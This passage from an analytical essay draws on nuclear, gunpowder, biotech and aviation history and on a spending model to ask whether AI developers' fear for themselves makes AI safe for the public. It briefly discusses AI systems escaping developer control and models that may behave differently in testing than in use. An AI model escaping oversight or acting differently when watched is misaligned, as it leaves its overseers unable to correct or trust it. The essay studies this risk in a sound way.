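Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument the following year in a classified report, LA-602. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, which heats the nuclei around them. The hot nuclei pass some of this energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than radiation carries it away. Where the three men lacked data, they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They still found that the losses always exceeded the gains, although the margin narrowed at higher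 temperatures. They ended by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and satisfactory experiments were lacking.

In the early 1950s, a new accelerator at Oak Ridge National Laboratory allowed physicists to take the missing measurements. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted the numbers. Nitrogen fused less readily than the report had assumed, so the report's conclusion was correct. By then the United States had tested more bombs, and the larger ones had reduced the estimated margin of safety.

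In a 1991 interview reproduced in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe called the idea that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere "absolute nonsense". He said his only worry at the test was that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, might not work. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets there on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Compton was less easily reassured, which Bethe said was because he had never seen Bethe's calculations.

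The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959 and reported that he had approved the test after calculating that the odds of disaster were slightly less than one in three million. Bethe later replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance of disaster. The figure is therefore poor evidence of what anyone calculated, but people still use it as a standard. The lowest estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) is 10 percent, which is 300,000 times the risk that Compton supposedly accepted.

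Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three of his students want AI companies to do a similar calculation. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* describes their proposal, under which a developer would have to work out the chance that an advanced system would escape human control. This would be useful because it would force developers to state their assumptions. But nobody has an equation for an AI system like the one the Trinity physicists had, which compared the rates at which energy was gained and lost and used known physics to put limits on both.

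Häggström compares the end of LA-602 with the report that OpenAI published alongside GPT-4. OpenAI released the model after writing that it was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that characterising these risks fully would take further research. Häggström mistakenly puts LA-602 before the Trinity test, so the parallel is less exact than he suggests. But Oppenheimer and Compton had already concluded in 1942 that more experiments were needed, and the test went ahead without those experiments.

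The Trinity case partly supports the self-protection argument, because people who would have died in the disaster investigated the risk and reached the right answer. But their fear wasn't strong enough to make them wait for the measurements, and if Bethe had been wrong, nobody would have been able to correct him.

### Castle Bravo

Nine years later, Los Alamos scientists got an important calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Castle Bravo test. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that the bomb's designers had predicted 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. The designers understood the underlying theory, but their model left out reactions of the bomb's lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen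 died.

The test's own observers also had reason to be afraid. In a mailing list post, *Re: Igniting the atmosphere ref*, Clark (2001) retells a story from the memoirs of Bernard O'Keefe, who attended many American bomb tests. Experienced observers 50 miles away reportedly thought for a few seconds that the atmosphere had caught fire. This evidence is second-hand, but a bomb almost twice as powerful as the highest prediction endangers everyone who relied on that prediction to choose a safe distance.

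The method used in LA-602 would not have caught this mistake. The report allowed for uncertainty by exaggerating the known reactions, which doesn't protect against a reaction missing from the list. Wiescher and Langanke point out that it did miss one, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into carbon-14. That reaction took place, and by the 1960s the tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. Unlike the reaction missed at Castle Bravo, which mattered a great deal, this one made no difference to the answer, because it uses up neutrons without releasing new ones and so could not have spread by itself.

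An AI developer is in the same position when it tests for a list of dangerous abilities. It can set very strict limits for each one and still learn nothing about a danger it hasn't thought of.

### Two deaths from one plutonium core

Some experts have died from dangers they understood well. On the night of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone at Los Alamos, stacking tungsten carbide blocks around a ball of plutonium, according to slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Enough blocks would start a chain reaction by reflecting neutrons back into the plutonium. A reaction began that night, and the radiation killed him later that year.

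Nine months after that accident, on 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment to colleagues with the same core when two hemispheres fell together. *The Slotin Accident*, from the Los Alamos Historical Society, includes the account of a man in the room who saw a blue light and felt intense heat. Slotin knocked the hemispheres apart with his hands, which stopped the reaction, and he died nine days later. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971), a table from the US Atomic Energy Commission, lists the same cause for both accidents, "hand stacking reflector."

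Both men had received an earlier, milder warning when they took part in a Los Alamos experiment called the Dragon, in which an unexpectedly large burst exposed staff to radiation without any long-term effects. Physicists kept assembling cores by hand after this accident, and even after a later one was fatal. They had originally worked that way because of wartime urgency, but they were still doing it in peacetime, when Slotin died.

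After his death Los Alamos halted this kind of work, according to the Nuclear Museum, and it later ran such experiments by remote control. These accidents support the view that people learn to be safe from smaller failures, but they also show that people can learn late, since keeping a distance from the plutonium was not a new idea in 1946. If a developer changes its methods only after a second accident, it has to survive that accident to become safe.

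### How far to trust a very small number

Remote control did not prevent calculation errors. The Atomic Energy Commission's table lists another accident at Los Alamos in April 1952, involving 92.4 kilograms of uranium, and gives the cause as "computation error." Such errors matter most when an expert claims that the chance of a disaster is tiny.

Ord and colleagues point out that a safety report only gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. The reader needs to know the overall chance, which also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

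P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a million. The argument looks excellent, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, but thinks the chance of disaster would be 1 percent if it did. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.999 in a million to the overall risk. The case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, mostly from the possible flaw. The report's estimate was a tenth of the bridge engineers' limit of 1 in 100,000, but the total is slightly above that limit.

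Lowering the calculated risk barely reduces the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which a physicist put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole at less than 1 in 10^40. Using that figure in the same sum lowers the total only from 11 to 10 in a million.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also discuss an influential safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator in New York State. The analysis used an argument with about 30 steps to put the chance of a disaster at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had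 a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong.

That argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied on the fact that similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies in space. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, even lower than the original. Finding a flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't show that the danger is real.

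The weakest number in the calculation is the 1 percent chance of disaster if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. If that chance were one in a million, the possibility of a flaw would add almost nothing to the estimated risk. Ord and colleagues deny that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody can describe how dropping a pencil might destroy the world, and refusing to drop it seems just as likely to do so. Advanced AI is different because many of the people who build it can describe how it might cause a catastrophe.

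This calculation matters most for people who say the danger is negligible. LeCun's estimate of roughly zero depends on his argument being right, so even a 5 percent chance that he is mistaken, with a 10 percent chance of disaster if he is, would raise the risk to 0.5 percent. Someone who already puts the risk at 10 percent has much less to correct. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. Rough numbers are useful as long as a developer doesn't treat them as measurements.

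A second, independent argument can help a great deal. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls from 11 in a million to about 1 in a million. The physicists who studied possible black holes at the Large Hadron Collider similarly used several arguments. They first argued that any black holes should evaporate. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably carry an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made similar ones that got trapped in the Earth or other bodies without harming them. If the black holes were stable and uncharged, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

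Ord and colleagues also recommend asking one team to assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real. AI developers can do this too, but their tests may all depend on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use. If that assumption has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1 percent if it is, the total risk is at least 10 in a million, so even a frightened developer could do ten times as much testing and be hardly any safer.

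## Safety engineering by people who shared the danger

Some builders of dangerous technology have lived beside it, travelled in it or handled it every day, and a few of them made it much safer. Their cases are the best historical evidence for the self-protection argument, although regulation, training or luck could also explain some of their success.

### Gunpowder on the Brandywine

Éleuthère Irénée du Pont, who had apprenticed with the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, began building gunpowder mills on the Brandywine in Delaware in 1802. One spark could destroy a mill and kill everyone inside. Du Pont lived at the works with his wife and seven children. According to Klein's *Two Centuries of Process Safety at DuPont*, at least one explosion injured his wife and badly damaged the house, and several family members eventually died of work-related causes.

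DuPont's *At our core* (2019) presents the location of du Pont's house as a deliberate choice to share his employees' risk. He may also have had a practical reason, since his plans for the site required that the director could see the whole plant from his windows.

He put the mills well apart and gave them thick granite walls on three sides. The roof and the side facing the river were light, so an explosion would blow out over the water. While the machinery mixed the ingredients, workers stood behind the stone walls, according to the Library of Congress (2021). The company also banned smoking and left its horses unshod to prevent sparks, according to American Heritage.

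Klein, a DuPont engineer, also quotes a notice from the doorway of the mills that barred employees from a new or rebuilt mill until a member of top management "has personally operated it." This rule made a manager the first person to face the danger from a badly built mill. It did much less to guard against later accidents, such as a spark six months afterward, because the manager was no longer there.

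In 1818 an explosion killed 34 people, still the worst accident in the company's history. Two years later another mill blew up, but nobody was hurt and the blast did not spread to other buildings. A company letter called this "a fair experiment" that had proved that the new construction worked, and its writer thought the works no longer had to fear a general explosion. But in 1847 a row of buildings exploded in a chain reaction that killed 18 workers. Invention & Technology's *Explosive Growth* (1998) reports that the mills had been running around the clock to fill orders for the Mexican War, although the timing alone doesn't show that haste caused the accident.

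Between 1802 and the closing of the yards in 1921, 288 explosions, or about five every two years, killed 228 people, according to the Hagley Museum and Library's *Mill Explosions*. The disasters of 1818 and 1847 and another in 1915, which killed 30, account for 82 of the deaths. The other 285 explosions killed 146 people, about one for every two explosions, as one would expect if the walls and the spacing usually worked. But nobody can say how many lives the design saved without figures from mills built differently.

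Du Pont could not prevent every spark, but the walls limited the damage from an explosion even when he didn't understand what had caused it. William Buchanan, an electrician who helped clear up after the 1915 disaster, said in an interview that he never heard what had caused it, and that the same was true of many others.

The Hagley interviews also show how differently people can react to the same danger. After an explosion sent Mary Perrone's husband to hospital, she persuaded his boss to move him to a job outdoors. Her husband kept asking to go back inside. One day the boss nearly agreed, then chose another man, who died in an explosion that day.

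The largest improvement in safety came a century after the du Ponts moved in. Klein reports that DuPont's fatality rate fell from 5.66 deaths per million working hours in 1910 to 0.09 by 1931. For an employee who worked 2,500 hours a year, the yearly chance of dying at work fell from about 1 in 70 to about 1 in 4,400. In 1911 the company set up safety commissions, which wrote formal rules, standardised designs and collected accident statistics, and in 1915 it added a central safety division.

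Danger to the family can't explain why the rate fell so sharply after 1910, because the family had faced that danger since 1802. The safety organisation is a better explanation, but probably not the only one. DuPont was expanding into dyes, paints and plastics, and it closed the powder yards in 1921, so its employees spent more of their hours on less dangerous work. The rate may also have been unusually high in 1910.

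The older figure also matters for the self-protection argument. The company's owners got the profits as well as some of the danger, and they kept the mills running for more than a century despite a remaining risk that few people would accept today. Their workers accepted that risk for wages, as Perrone suggested when she said "You gotta eat" about her husband's job.

### Rickover's naval reactors

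Admiral Hyman Rickover led the programme that put nuclear reactors in American submarines and ships. The Tides of History's *Sea Stories the Admiral's Drawers feat the Captain* (2024) includes an account by a retired captain who sailed with him twice. The captain says Rickover made it his policy to ride on every nuclear ship during its first sea trials, starting with the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine. Rickover explained his concern for safety by saying, "I have a son. I love my son," and he wanted everything he did to be safe enough that he would be happy for his son to operate it. The Naval Submarine League says he designed each ship with the thought that his son would be in the crew.

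The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* reports that American nuclear-powered vessels have travelled more than 179 million miles without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. It attributes this record to Rickover's perfectionism.

That record covers only reactors. In April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people aboard, including employees of the shipyard that had just overhauled it. Bowdoin College's *Rickover's Testimony* says the disaster made Rickover realise that existing safety measures needed immediate changes. The shipyard employees aboard shared the danger of their own work, but that did not prevent the sinking.

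A sea trial exposed Rickover to danger for a few days, while the crew would live with the reactor for years. That short exposure gave him a personal reason to worry about faults that might appear on a first voyage, but not about a pipe that might crack a decade later. The trips probably did more good by letting him watch the ship and crew at work, and by reminding every shipyard that he would be aboard, than by putting him at risk.

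Rickover's remark about his son sets a stricter standard than the wish to survive a sea trial. Rickover stood to gain much more from a working submarine, in career and reputation, than a young sailor did. Safety is adequate if the people exposed to the danger would accept the risk, and Rickover came closer to that test by asking what he would accept for his son.

Shared danger also influenced the engineering, although the crew faced most of the danger. The Atomic Energy Commission had put its reactor testing station in a remote part of Idaho. According to a history from the Idaho National Laboratory, the commission relied on isolation and engineered safeguards to reduce the consequences of an accident. A submarine crew can't be isolated from its reactor, so the navy had to work harder to prevent accidents.

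But Rickover had advantages that most worried engineers lack. The navy and the Atomic Energy Commission set up the programme jointly, and a single organisation under his command ran it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster* says the programme stood out for the extraordinary care it took in selecting and training people. He had no commercial rival, and Congress funded the work. A frightened engineer without his authority might have wanted the same precautions and failed to get them.

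### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Many operators of American commercial reactors had trained in Rickover's navy, but the commercial industry did not match the navy's record. In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. Two months later a congressional subcommittee asked Rickover to describe the navy's approach to reactor safety, which he did in his *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979).

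The companies that ran the plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants and presses them to improve. Drawing on well over 100 interviews, Rees found in *Hostages of Each Other* that safety practices had been appalling before the accident and that INPO became a powerful force for change. He presents this as a surprising success for self-regulation.

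Executives at a utility's head office were in little physical danger from their reactors, so the danger they shared was mainly commercial. The book's title refers to how a serious accident at one company's plant could turn the public and the government against every company in the industry.

A calculation shows why this would lead companies to police one another. Suppose 50 operators each have a 1 percent chance of a serious accident in the next decade, and a single accident would close the whole industry. The chance of closure is 39.5 percent. An operator that makes its own plants perfectly safe reduces this only to 38.9 percent. If all 50 operators halve their risk, it falls to 22.2 percent. Each operator therefore has much more to gain from a body that makes everyone careful than from perfecting its own plants.

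It also helped that most American utilities were regional monopolies at the time, so a company lost no customers by teaching another how to run its reactors safely.

Rees's account leaves room for a different explanation. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the extra regulation and stronger enforcement that followed the accident, along with the protesters against new plants, who became expert in each plant's faults. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could fine an operator or shut its plant, so INPO's members had to fear the regulator as well as each other. The two bodies still work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *Eighth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019). Since the industry had both INPO and a regulator throughout this period, its history can't show what INPO would have achieved alone.

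American commercial reactors went the next four decades without another meltdown, but this is weak evidence of INPO's effect because meltdowns are rare anyway. Near-accidents are more frequent and can teach some of the same lessons, so Blandford and May's *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* examines them together with the disasters.

The improvement also had limits. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing at 62 or more plants. The NRC had declared some of these problems resolved as early as 1978. One of them, a weakness in the emergency sumps that could lead to a melted core, had reappeared four times in the 11 years since it was supposedly resolved. POGO was campaigning for tougher regulation, and its report counted missing improvements rather than accidents. Still, 17 years after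 Three Mile Island, fear of another such accident had not been enough to get the known repairs done.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after a reactor core partly melted. Biologists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, stopped some of their experiments before anyone was hurt.

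The dispute began partly in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University. Two of his graduate students, Janet Mertz and John Morrow, planned experiments that caused both fear and excitement, and the laboratory abandoned some of them (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). The worry was that altered bacteria might infect a laboratory worker and then spread.

In April 1974 Berg and a small group of colleagues agreed to ask researchers everywhere to pause the experiments that seemed most dangerous. These were experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that could make bacteria more toxic or drug-resistant, as Time's *Doomsday* explains. The group published its letter in *Science* in July. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,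 1973-1980*.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed on two kinds of protection. Physical containment uses barriers such as sealed cabinets to keep organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment uses bacteria that cannot survive outside it, for example because they need a nutrient that only laboratory staff supply. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* says the meeting's guidelines became the model for those of the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research.

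Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments with no documented harm to public health. Most experts now think the danger was very small, so this record doesn't show that the precautions prevented a disaster. The episode is better evidence about the freedom premise, because it shows that competing researchers can all stop when a respected group asks them to.

Researchers had at least three motives for stopping, and nobody has measured how much each one counted:

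- **Fear of infection.** Laboratory staff would have been the first to fall ill. But a biologist who feared only her own experiments could simply have cancelled them. To want a moratorium for selfish reasons, she had to fear an infection spreading from somebody else's laboratory.
- **Concern for the public.** Berg's group published its appeal openly and asked for an international conference to assess the hazards. This is what one would expect from people worried about strangers, although it also protected their reputations.
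- **Fear of regulation.** Lawyers and reporters attended the conference, so the scientists knew that outsiders were watching. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) lists the threats of regulation and the public outcry among the troubles that followed Berg's decision to speak out. Since they came afterwards, they explain the original appeal less well than they explain why scientists later agreed to strict rules.

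The moratorium was also a fairly small sacrifice, since it lasted about seven months from the letter's publication and covered only some experiments. Grace, who studied Asilomar as an example of reducing risk, notes that the technology was only a few years old. Few careers or companies depended on it yet. Yi's history covers hopes of making money from gene cloning, and a pause would have been harder to arrange once companies had formed to pursue them.

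### People who fly the aircraft they build

Amateur aircraft builders provide a more direct test of how much a personal stake improves safety. Most of them make the first flight themselves, and the regulator leaves most safety decisions to them. If wanting to stay alive were enough, their aircraft should compare well with factory-built ones on safety.

In the United States, an aircraft counts as amateur-built if hobbyists did more than half of the fabrication and assembly, usually from a kit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, compared them with similar factory-built aircraft in *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012). These are the rates for 2010, the last year of the comparison:

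| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | Amateur-built | Factory-built |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 21.17 | 9.49 |
| Fatal accidents | 5.27 | 1.56 |

Amateur-built aircraft had more than twice as many accidents per hour flown and more than three times as many fatal ones. The gap was usually wider in the previous decade. ATSB's *Amateur-built aircraft Part 2* found a similar pattern in Australia between 1988 and 2010, with three times the accident rate and over five times the rate of fatal or serious-injury accidents.

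In 2010, there were 2.26 fatal accidents for every 1,000 amateur-built aircraft in the United States. The owners may not have known this figure, but they were accepting considerable danger for a hobby.

Their aircraft rarely broke up in the air. Engine failure and loss of control in flight were the most common problems, each causing about 23 percent of accidents, compared with about 14 percent for factory-built aircraft. In the accidents from 2011 that the NTSB examined closely, simple mistakes included a badly installed coolant fitting that caused one engine to overheat, and loose or cross-threaded spark plugs that led to two other accidents.

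The NTSB thought that many accidents involving loss of engine power could be avoided if aircraft builders had to document a functional test of the fuel system. Builders were already free to do this test thoroughly, and their lives depended on the result. Only 24 percent of the builders in the 2011 accidents said that an expert had inspected their work during construction. The regulator checked the finished aircraft once, then let the builders themselves certify that they had completed the test flights.

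Part of the gap comes from how the aircraft are flown rather than how they are built. Pilots who crashed amateur-built aircraft had more total flying experience than those who crashed factory-built ones (a median of 1,000 hours versus 810), but less experience in the type of aircraft they crashed (a median of 61 hours versus 152). About 9 percent of the amateur-built aircraft had flown less than 10 hours when they crashed, compared with 0.3 percent of the factory-built ones.

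The overall rates also mix builders with people who bought an amateur-built aircraft second-hand. In 2011, buyers owned 125 of the 227 aircraft involved in accidents, but they made up about 27 percent of respondents with a finished aircraft in a survey by the builders' association. If the survey was representative and both groups flew equally often, buyers had accidents about 3.3 times as often as builders. Applying the 2011 split to the 2010 rate of 21 accidents per 100,000 hours gives a rate of roughly 13 for builders, which is much lower but still above the factory-built rate of 9.49.

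That estimate is rough because respondents volunteered for the survey, and the official aircraft register can't show how many owners are builders. But the estimate suggests that knowing an aircraft well is an advantage. Kitplanes' *Amateur-Built Aircraft Safety Study* similarly warns that buyers may not anticipate an experimental aircraft's handling quirks.

The comparison has other limits. Flight hours are estimated from a survey, but the NTSB thinks its method probably overstates the accident rate of factory-built aircraft, so the true gap may be wider. But AVweb reports that some amateur-built types do about as well as comparable production aircraft, and it blames many fatal accidents on poor judgement, such as unnecessary low flying. People who choose this hobby may also mind danger less than other pilots do.

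The record seems to have improved since. In AviationPros' *Amateur-Built Aircraft Accident Totals Drop to Historic Lows*, the builders' association says that fatal accidents in amateur-built aircraft reached historic lows in the year to September 2017. In a broader category that also includes research aircraft and some light-sport aircraft, fatal accidents fell from 49 to 45, well below the regulator's limit of 59. These figures are totals, though, not rates per flight hour.

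Most factory engineers will never fly in the aircraft they design, so they usually have less to fear from them than amateur builders have from theirs. But factory engineers have more experience, and a regulator must approve their designs before the aircraft can go on sale. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two advantages. It does show that amateur builders' strong personal stake didn't make up for lacking them.

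### What the successes had in common

The table compares the four successes with the amateur builders on the conditions most likely to turn fear into safety.

| Case | Quick, visible harm | Known cause | Power to stop work | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder mills | Yes | Often not | Owners | Almost none at first |
| Naval reactors | Likely in an accident | Mostly | Rickover | Navy and Atomic Energy Commission |
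| Nuclear operators | Yes | Yes, after investigation | Operators and regulator | Strong |
| Recombinant DNA | None occurred | Only suspected | Scientists and funders | Funder's rules, after Asilomar |
| Amateur-built aircraft | Yes | Often | Builders | Light |

In all four successes, the people who worried about the danger could stop the work or get others to stop. That power isn't enough for safety, because an amateur aircraft builder also has it and can choose not to fly. Most of the successes also had outside enforcement, which he lacks. The early du Ponts didn't have it either, and their works became much less deadly only after the company set up formal rules and inspections.

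Quick, visible harm helps because it makes the danger hard to deny, and knowing the cause helps people see what to change. Neither was essential, since the biologists acted on a suspicion and the du Ponts built walls against explosions they often couldn't explain. But both groups could imagine the disaster in enough detail to design a barrier against it.

The successful builders also got to keep their technology. The du Ponts still sold gunpowder, the navy still got its submarines, and the biologists were back at work within a year. None of these cases shows what people do when the only safe choice is to give up a technology for good.

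Competition was also weak in most of these cases. Rickover had no rival selling submarines to the same navy, and the utilities rarely competed for customers. The biologists did compete, but they agreed to pause together. An AI developer can stop only its own work, and it may lose customers by taking precautions.

### The problem of choosing cases by their outcome

These four cases are well known partly because they turned out well. DuPont survived, so it has a company history, an engineer who wrote about its safety record, and a museum on the site of its mills. A powder maker who lived beside his mill and died in an explosion there in his second year of business probably has none of these.

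Suppose 100 gunpowder mill owners lived beside their mills, another 100 lived safely in town, and five in each group had good safety records. A historian looking for safe mills whose owners lived nearby would find five examples, even though living nearby had made no difference. To measure the effect of living nearby, the historian would also have to count the mills with poor records and the owners who lived in town.

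The same weakness applies to a list of builders who died, such as the two physicists at Los Alamos and the early users of radium and X-rays.

The data on amateur-built aircraft largely avoid this problem, because the NTSB tried to count every accident and estimated how much the whole fleet flew, including the aircraft that never crashed. Of the five cases, only this one has a proper comparison group, and it supports the self-protection argument least.

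## Whether protecting the developer protects the public

A developer of advanced AI endangers people who never agreed to the risk, unlike an amateur pilot who builds a bad aircraft and mainly endangers himself. The developer could therefore protect itself quite well and still leave the public in more danger than the public would accept. This can happen even if a disaster would kill the developer too, and it happens more easily if the harm falls on other people.

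### How much safety a developer would buy for itself

Suppose a developer is about to launch a system and must decide how much to spend on safety. Call its spending x, the chance of disaster after that spending p(x), and the loss it would suffer in a disaster L. If it cares only about itself, it will try to minimise

x + p(x)L

which is the cost of safety plus the developer's expected loss. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, uses an expression of this form to study how people who might cause accidents respond to the law.

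Suppose also that each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so that

p(x) = p₀ × e^(−kx)

where p₀ is the risk with no safety spending and k measures how well the spending works. One more dollar lowers the developer's expected loss by k × p(x) × L dollars. The developer stops when this falls to one dollar, which leaves a residual risk of

1/(kL)

A developer leaves more risk in place when it has less to lose. Halving its potential loss doubles the residual risk.

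For illustration, let the risk be 10 percent without any spending and let k be 1 per billion dollars, so each billion spent removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk. The developer has 5,000 staff, values each of their lives at $10 million and would also lose a company worth $1 trillion in a disaster. A planner who cares about everyone counts 8 billion lives at $1 million each. The table also shows a developer that counts only its staff and one that gives a little weight to outsiders.

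| Whose losses count | Loss counted | Safety spending | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | $50 billion | $1.6 billion | 1 in 50 |
| Staff and company | $1.05 trillion | $4.7 billion | 1 in 1,050 |
| Staff, company and 1 percent of everyone's losses | $81 trillion | $9.0 billion | 1 in 81,000 |
| Everyone | $8,000 trillion | $13.6 billion | 1 in 8 million |

The developer that counts losses to its staff and company removes about 99 percent of the original risk, which it might sincerely describe as a huge effort. But the remaining risk is about 7,600 times what the planner would leave. Spending another $8.9 billion to match the planner would lower the developer's own expected loss by less than $1 billion, so it has no selfish reason to do so. The same spending would lower humanity's expected loss by about $7.6 trillion.

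A disaster that killed everyone would kill the developer's staff too, but nearly all the harm would fall on people who had no part in the developer's decisions. Economists call such harm an external cost. If the developer has 5,000 staff, the danger to them gives it a reason to consider their lives, but not those of the other 8 billion people.

The staff's fear for their own lives also explains only part of the developer's caution. If the developer considered only their deaths, it would accept a 1 in 50 chance of disaster. Most of the extra safety comes from its wish to avoid losing a trillion-dollar company. Even this may overstate its caution, because if everyone died, nobody would be left to bear that loss.

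### What the result depends on

The factor of 7,600 is the planner's loss divided by the developer's, so it doesn't depend on the starting risk or on how well safety spending works, provided both spend something. But the amount they spend depends heavily on k. If safety costs 100 times as much, the developer still spends about $4.9 billion, which lowers the risk only from 10 percent to 9.5 percent. The planner spends about $900 billion and lowers it to 1 in 80,000. A self-interested developer therefore underspends by many more dollars when safety is expensive.

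Another assumption of the model is that more spending can always reduce risk further. If nobody knew how to remove the last percentage point of risk, the developer would leave a total risk of about 1.1 percent and the planner about 1 percent. They would differ much more over whether to launch. The developer's expected loss would be about $11.5 billion, so a prize of $20 billion would more than cover that loss and its safety spending. The expected loss to everyone combined would be about $80 trillion, so the planner would launch only if the system's benefits to the world exceeded that.

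Those benefits could be very large if the system cured diseases, and a planner who counted them might accept more danger than the table suggests. But a developer that considers only itself also leaves out most of the public's benefits, so its choice would match the public's only by luck.

A little concern for strangers makes a large difference. A developer that gives outsiders' losses 1 percent of their full weight leaves about one seventy-seventh of the risk that a purely selfish one leaves. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that many of the people who run companies care about what their products do to others. They analyse companies as if they wanted only profit because this is the worst case, but warn that treating companies this way can make them behave that way. They may well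 be right about their colleagues, but trusting developers because they care about others is different from trusting them because they want to protect themselves. The self-protection argument was supposed to work even for selfish developers.

### Harms that mostly spare the developer

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. It classes loss of control, where a system escapes its developer's direction, as a malfunction. An uncontrolled system could harm its developer as well as everyone else, so the self-protection argument fits this risk best.

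Developers' interest in their own safety usually does much less to protect the public from malicious use. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images of real people made without their consent. The victims of such images suffer psychological and social harm that isn't included in the cost of developing the model. Bengio and colleagues call this a typical market failure, and add that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace to their source.

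In the model, a developer spends nothing to reduce a danger unless its own loss would exceed 1/(k × p₀), which is $10 billion with the numbers used above. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that criminals will use its system for fraud that costs the public $100 billion and the developer $5 billion in lost business. The developer would spend nothing to prevent the fraud, while someone who counted the whole loss would spend $2.3 billion and cut the risk to 1 percent.

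Malicious use can still harm the developer. A customer who used a model to make a dangerous virus could start a pandemic that infected the developer's staff. But many malfunctions hurt only the user. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Those models scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable ones. A developer could therefore make its model sound warmer without seeing the added errors in its test results or being harmed by them.

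What matters for self-protection is thus who gets hurt, not whether somebody intended the harm:

| Harm | Danger to the developer's staff | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control on a global scale | As great as anyone's | Everything it owns |
| Pandemic started with a model's help | Similar to the public's | Lawsuits and regulation, if anyone traces it |
| Fraud by customers | Small | Some lost business |
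| Sexual images made without consent | Small | Some bad publicity |
| Unsafe medical advice | Small | Lawsuits, if patients can prove the cause |

Some precautions help against several of these harms. A developer that watches its agents for signs of escape may also notice a customer using them to rob a bank. But even perfect isolation of its test environments would not help a woman whose photograph a customer has turned into pornography. A developer that fears only for itself will tend to choose narrow precautions such as isolation, even when a broader one would do more good for the same money.

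The Castle Bravo test shows how people can protect themselves without protecting others. Its observers stayed 50 miles away for their own safety, but that did nothing to protect people downwind from the fallout.

### Risks people choose for themselves

A developer and a member of the public who faced the same danger might still reasonably disagree about whether it was acceptable. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr argued that people accept much higher risks from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. An amateur pilot may accept a considerable chance of dying in his own aircraft and still object to a much smaller chance that a neighbour's aircraft will fall on his house.

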